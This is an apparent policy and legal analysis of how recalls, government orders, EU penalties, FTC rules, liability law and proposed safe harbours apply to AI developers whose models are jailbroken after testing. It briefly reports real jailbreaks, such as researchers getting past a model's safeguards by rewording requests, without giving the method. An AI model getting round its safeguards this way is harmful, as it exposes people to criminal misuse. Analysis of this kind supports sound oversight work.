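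Fortune (2024) quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, as saying Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". A good remedy can prevent many crashes without preventing all of them, so twenty crashes don't prove him right. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) therefore demanded weekly mileage for cars with and without the update, among other records. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

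NHTSA treated predictable misuse of Autopilot by drivers as a problem with the product, and Tesla said in its recall notice that its controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be responsible for safeguards that fail against common jailbreaks. But the drivers who misused Autopilot were careless, and hardly any of them wanted to crash. Controls are much harder to design against people who want to cause harm.

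### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer match for a hosted model, because Waymo owns them all and can update them itself. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses. All the affected vehicles had the new version by the time Waymo filed the recall report, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

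In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Most incidents came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the period after it was also longer. In 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Suppose that, at that mileage, they had 10 incidents in the 10 weeks before a repair and 15 in the 50 weeks after it (invented figures). Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen by 70%, from 0.5 to 0.15 per million miles.

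Nobody outside Anthropic can make this calculation for the classifier it added to Fable 5, because the company hasn't published how many jailbreaks succeeded per million requests before and after adding it. Anthropic may not know these rates either, since a successful jailbreak can look like ordinary use.

NHTSA has responded more mildly in other cases. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might drive into closed freeway construction zones, and made an interim change while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had already released several updates, and the incidents had caused only minor damage. The agency said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect and that it could act again (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon'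 feature*). A narrow jailbreak that adds little to what attackers can already do probably deserves similar treatment, with a quick repair, a public record and the option to reopen the case.

### Proposals to regulate AI like drugs, planes or finance

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested licensing AI much as the FDA approves drugs. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called this a terrible idea, noting that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach patients and that people die waiting for it. Most of those years go into research and trials, however, and the FDA's own review usually takes about a year or less. The objection is still fair, because a year is a long time for a frontier model and cyber defenders are worse off when the best tools arrive late.

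*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for an approval process for frontier models and lists reforms that a government should make first. It notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most were approved because their makers showed that they resembled older devices, so they are poor evidence that regulators could judge something as new as a frontier model.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) uses clinical trials to argue that AI companies should not judge their own products. But drug companies pay for and run most of their own trials. The FDA is independent because it sets the rules, examines the data and can refuse approval. CAISI can't refuse approval, and no CAISI rule forces developers to hand over all their results.

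On June 10, 2026, the day after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an agency modelled on the FAA. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Two days later, the government in effect reversed the release of Fable 5, without the standards or procedures that the FAA has to follow.

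Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different design in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by industry and polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later might have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Industry money could pay for better experts than CAISI can afford, but the body would depend on the companies it tested. Testing before release also does little about a jailbreak found a week later, unless the body can reopen its decision, and Amodei's version is clearer on that point.

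Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser, argued in June that the voluntary testing programme was really a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials running it. It predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, because officials allowed GPT-5.6's general release about two weeks later, but they still have not said what a model must do to pass.

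An open standard would be difficult to write. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) supports learning from clinical research and aviation, but warns that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about medical outcomes or airworthiness standards. A clinical trial can count heart attacks, for example, whereas AI testers would first have to agree on how many hours of failed attacks show that a model's safeguards are good enough, who should carry out those attacks, and what access they should have.

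Other industries mostly got strict rules after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that American drug makers did not need approval before selling a drug until a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders pushed for federal regulation in the 1920s because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without it, and Congress passed a law in 1926. But the government substantially raised its standards only after later accidents, including the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon.

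## Whether earlier testing protects the developer

Submitting a model for testing does not make a developer in the United States or the European Union immune to the consequences if someone later finds a jailbreak. The government might still order the model off the market, a regulator might fine the company, injured people might sue it, and customers might stop trusting it. The earlier testing can, however, help the developer show that it was careful.

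### Government orders

The June 2 executive order does not guarantee that a tested model can stay on sale. It does not change agencies' existing powers or create any right that a developer could enforce in court. A company that gives officials 30 days of access to its model can therefore receive an export-control letter the week after release, as can a company that refuses. CAISI and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted it.

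Anthropic has also claimed that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Even if an official did approve it, the company would have struggled to rely on that approval in court. A rule called estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on, but courts rarely apply it against the government.

In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy employee asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed its advice, which was wrong, and lost six months of benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because officials can't authorise payments that Congress hasn't authorised. The Office of Personnel Management later applied the ruling to a man who had taken a government job after two senior officials promised him a pension waiver. Nobody disputed that they had made the promise, but they had no authority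 to make it, so he didn't get the waiver.

Those cases were about public money, which only Congress can authorise officials to spend, so they don't settle what would happen to a developer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services of Crawford County, Inc.* (1984) is closer to a developer's situation. A health care provider had relied on spoken advice about Medicare's rules from someone with no power to make policy, and the Court held that relying on it was unreasonable. A developer that relied on a phone call from a White House aide would have a similar problem. The Justice Department has argued that if courts enforced officials' mistakes, officials could in effect change the law without Congress.

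The Supreme Court has never completely ruled out estoppel against the government. But an assurance given before launch would still be weak evidence, because the official could not have known about a jailbreak found later.

Assurances are more useful against punishment for past conduct. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned most of the convictions. By the same reasoning, an official's approval might protect a developer from prosecution for having released a model, but wouldn't entitle the developer to keep selling it.

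Testing could even lead the government to suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then order the suspension.

### Penalties

Testing matters more to European regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by red-teaming, so a developer that skips this has already broken the law. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether developers that signed the code of practice follow it, and that other developers may receive more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take into account the developer's commitments under the code.

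This is still well short of immunity. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a good testing record is evidence against negligence. But a developer that refuses a request to withdraw a model can be fined for the refusal, however well it tested the model. The code also covers monitoring after release, so a developer that tests thoroughly and then ignores a serious jailbreak isn't following the code.

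In the United States, advertising good test results can itself lead to penalties. The FTC expects companies to have reasonable evidence before they make factual claims. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing.

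A developer that claimed nobody could jailbreak its model would be taking the same risk. It would be safer to say that testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but even a true statement can mislead if the testers tested an earlier version or found several narrow jailbreaks. Developers that quote government testers should therefore also say what the testers examined and for how long.

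### Three cases about medical products

If someone used a jailbroken model to injure another person, the victim's lawsuit against the developer would usually be under state law. The victim might claim that the developer was negligent, meaning it took less care than a reasonable company would, or that the model was a defective product. The developer's strongest defense would be preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Three Supreme Court cases show when a federal review has this effect.

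In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery, even though the FDA had cleared the device. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them. But the FDA had cleared the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to older devices, and the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that this kind of clearance creates no device-specific federal requirements for her claims to conflict with. The Court noted that these reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval.

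*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during heart surgery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, and the Court ruled 8 to 1 that this approval blocked claims of negligence and strict liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012). The same preemption clause applied in both cases, so the different outcomes came from the type of FDA review. The Court described the shorter process as "focused on equivalence, not safety", as quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008). After full approval, the maker generally can't change the design in ways that affect safety without going back to the FDA. Patients can still sue if the maker violated the FDA's own requirements.

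The third case, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), shows that even a deep and binding review may not protect a manufacturer from liability. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of this danger but didn't forbid the method. The Court upheld a $6.7 million award 6 to 3, reasoning that Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs and that the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission. Two years later, the Court barred similar suits against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the original label.

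### What the cases mean for a tested model

Voluntary AI tests almost certainly don't preempt injury claims. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, possibly more than the FDA spends on a full device approval, but they imposed no requirements on Anthropic, and no federal statute gives their findings any effect on state law. *Levine* is a further obstacle to preemption for developers of hosted models, because they can add a classifier within days without anyone's permission.

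This could change if Congress required developers to get government approval for a model's safeguards and for any later changes to them. A developer could then argue, as Medtronic did in *Riegel*, that a state jury could not require a different design. Developers would also take longer to fix jailbreaks, unless the government approved some changes in advance.

Even without preemption, a court can treat testing as evidence of care. A developer that invited skilled outsiders to attack its model, fixed what they found and had them check the fixes looks more responsible than one that did none of this. Ropes & Gray warns that if most developers join the government's voluntary programme, taking part may become the standard that courts expect. A developer that stayed out would then have to explain why.

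Following industry practice doesn't always protect a developer from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, a developer whose rivals all tested for 100 hours could still be negligent if it did the same when a reasonable company would have tested for 1,000.

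Test results can also help the person suing. If testers found a jailbreak and the developer released the model without fixing it, the developer can't say that it didn't know about it. It may also have to pay punitive damages, which many states allow when a company consciously ignores a serious danger. Someone suing OpenAI could use its account of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 against it, though OpenAI could reply that it worked to fix them and warned the public that others were likely.

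The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the injury. Courts are less likely to accept this when the crime was foreseeable, and red-teaming reports tend to make it look foreseeable. A better defence may be that the attacker could have done the same with other tools, but that defence has little to do with how well the developer tested its own model.

Few courts have ruled on such questions. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) mentions pending defamation and wrongful death cases against AI companies, and one that was settled. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that courts have been inconsistent in applying product liability to software. It has drafted a state bill to settle the matter, arguing partly that only developers have the test results that show whether a model is reasonably safe.

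### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it tested the model thoroughly.

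Under the directive, a maker can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose testers examine a hosted model in January, someone reports a jailbreak in March, and a criminal uses the jailbreak in May. If the developer could have repaired the safeguards but didn't, it can't defend itself by showing that the model seemed safe in January.

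Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Clean test results would help somewhat, but the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, which may be more than the developer's testers found. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in just two days by rewording requests, so a developer could hardly have called that kind of flaw undiscoverable.

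Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, such as test reports, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. A criminal's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work, so a company can't use it to recover its losses when a criminal breaks into its network. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Courts will also have to decide what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and developers will argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model to resist every jailbreak. That argument is reasonable for a new and difficult technique, but much weaker for one that the developer has known about for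 months.

### The arguments over a safe harbour

A statutory safe harbour would give developers protection they lack under current law. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents: ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for precautions such as outside audits, and a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault.

Supporters of immunity expect it to encourage testing. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on tests that reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Victims who sue win full compensation 30% of the time, and the developer considers only its own costs. (All these figures are invented.)

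| Rule and developer's choice | Developer's expected cost ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) | Harm that nobody compensates ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, developer skips the tests | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| No safe harbour, developer runs the tests | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Safe harbour that requires these tests | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe harbour that accepts a useless $1 million test | 1 | 20 | 20 |

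Without a safe harbour, the developer skips the tests because they cost more than they save it in damages. A safe harbour that requires the tests makes running them the cheaper choice. The tests halve the expected harm, and uncompensated harm falls from $14 million to $10 million. But anyone who is still injured gets nothing, and if the required test is useless, the safe harbour is worse than no law. If victims won every case, the developer would run effective tests without a safe harbour, since $5 million of testing would save it $10 million in damages.

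This approach therefore depends on the quality of the required tests, which is hard to specify in a statute. A test that was demanding when a legislature chose it may be easy to pass two years later.

The second argument for a safe harbour is that it would encourage candour. Ropes & Gray points out that vulnerability data a company shares through the government's clearinghouse could later become evidence against it. Companies that fear this may share less or avoid looking for problems. But the solution can be narrower than immunity. American law already bars people who sue after an air crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI test reports would encourage openness without leaving victims uncompensated.

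Developers also want legal certainty, because the cost of a catastrophe is hard to insure against when nobody knows how courts will treat AI models. But immunity is hard to take away once an industry has developed under it, and Schonander and MacCarthy warn against repeating the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 law that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In their view, the law helped build the modern internet but also allowed platforms to spread disinformation and harm children.

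### Bills that offered protection

California's SB 813 originally included a safe harbour, but the version that became law did not. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The certificate had to be valid at the time of the injury, so the private body could have ended the protection by withdrawing the certificate after a serious jailbreak. This is a sensible way to deal with outdated tests.

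Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that SB 813 stalled that year and that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned to change the bill's legal protection. The version enacted in September 2026 appears to offer no such protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the law gives a state agency until January 2028 to begin work on selecting and regulating expert organisations that assess AI risks.

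Illinois' SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers more. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency.

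The bill does not require a good test result for immunity. A developer could sign an agreement with CAISI, receive an alarming report and keep its immunity unless a court found the release reckless. It would also keep its immunity if it was careless, but not reckless, about a jailbreak reported after release. Because the immunity covers only the largest disasters, a careless developer might have to pay compensation if 99 people were injured but not if 100 were.

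OpenAI backed the bill, but Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the bill went to a committee in February, and it does not appear to have passed. Illinois legislators did pass a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

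Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in Congress, but it has not become law. It would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors or lawyers rely on an AI product that makes a mistake, so it wouldn't cover a criminal's jailbreak. Developers would have to publish detailed information about the product and its instructions. They could lose their immunity if they discovered a serious new way for the product to fail, didn't update that information within 30 days, and someone was harmed as a result. A safe harbour for frontier models could include a similar condition, but it should require developers to fix the failure as well as disclose it.

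The FRONTIER Act would give the outside assessors immunity, except for wilful misconduct, but would not protect the developers who hire them. It would preempt state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, while keeping general laws that don't target AI developers. A broad preemption clause without that exception could block ordinary injury claims, because the Court in *Riegel* treated them as state "requirements". According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, another bill would do this, leaving victims of catastrophic injuries with no recourse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state AI laws.

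The AI AGENT Act would offer more modest protection. Certification would create a presumption that a company had complied with the bill's own rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The presumption would help the company with a regulator but wouldn't necessarily defeat an injury claim.

Several other proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act would create federal claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause,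 even if they had been careful. Democrats are about to control both houses of Congress, so these ideas probably have better prospects than broad immunity.

### Reputation

Testing may protect a developer's reputation best when outsiders can see the results. Customers can't credit a company for passing a secret review, and they have reason to be skeptical of the company's own summary of the results. An official endorsement can also lose its value quickly. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did little to protect Boeing's reputation after the second crash, and it hurt the FAA's reputation. No study appears to have measured how testing affects customers' trust in an AI developer after a jailbreak.

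### The same jailbreak in two models

Suppose two companies release equally capable hosted models in January 2027, in the United States and Europe. Government testers spend 3,000 hours on one model and find no universal jailbreak. The other company does no red-teaming. In March, criminals use the same jailbreak on both models to attack two American hospitals, one with each model. At each hospital, two patients die and the hospital loses $40 million.

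| | Tested model | Untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Government orders | Commerce can restrict it | Commerce can restrict it, and officials may be less patient |
| EU penalties | Testing is evidence against negligence and may reduce a fine | Failure to test is itself a breach |
| FTC | Exposed if it exaggerated the test results | Exposed if it claimed the model was safe |
| American lawsuits | No preemption, but evidence of care | No preemption, and evidence of carelessness |
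| Reputation | Can point to the tests, if it can publish them | Has to explain why it didn't test |

The tested developer is better off in most respects, but the families can still sue it. They would have to prove that the developer was careless or its model was defective, and that the criminals couldn't easily have done the same without the model. The hospitals would find it harder to recover their $40 million, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

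If the hospitals had been in France, the families could have sued either developer under the new EU rules without proving carelessness, so the 3,000 hours of testing would have mattered much less.

The tested developer would also lose its advantage if the testers had found the jailbreak in December and the company had released the model without fixing it. The company would then have known about the danger, while its competitor could say it hadn't known.

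The companies' response in March also matters. Suppose both learn of the jailbreak on the same day. The untested developer blocks it within two days, while the tested one waits three weeks and criminals attack another hospital in the meantime. The January tests would barely help the tested developer defend itself over the second attack, because it already knew about the jailbreak and could have blocked it.
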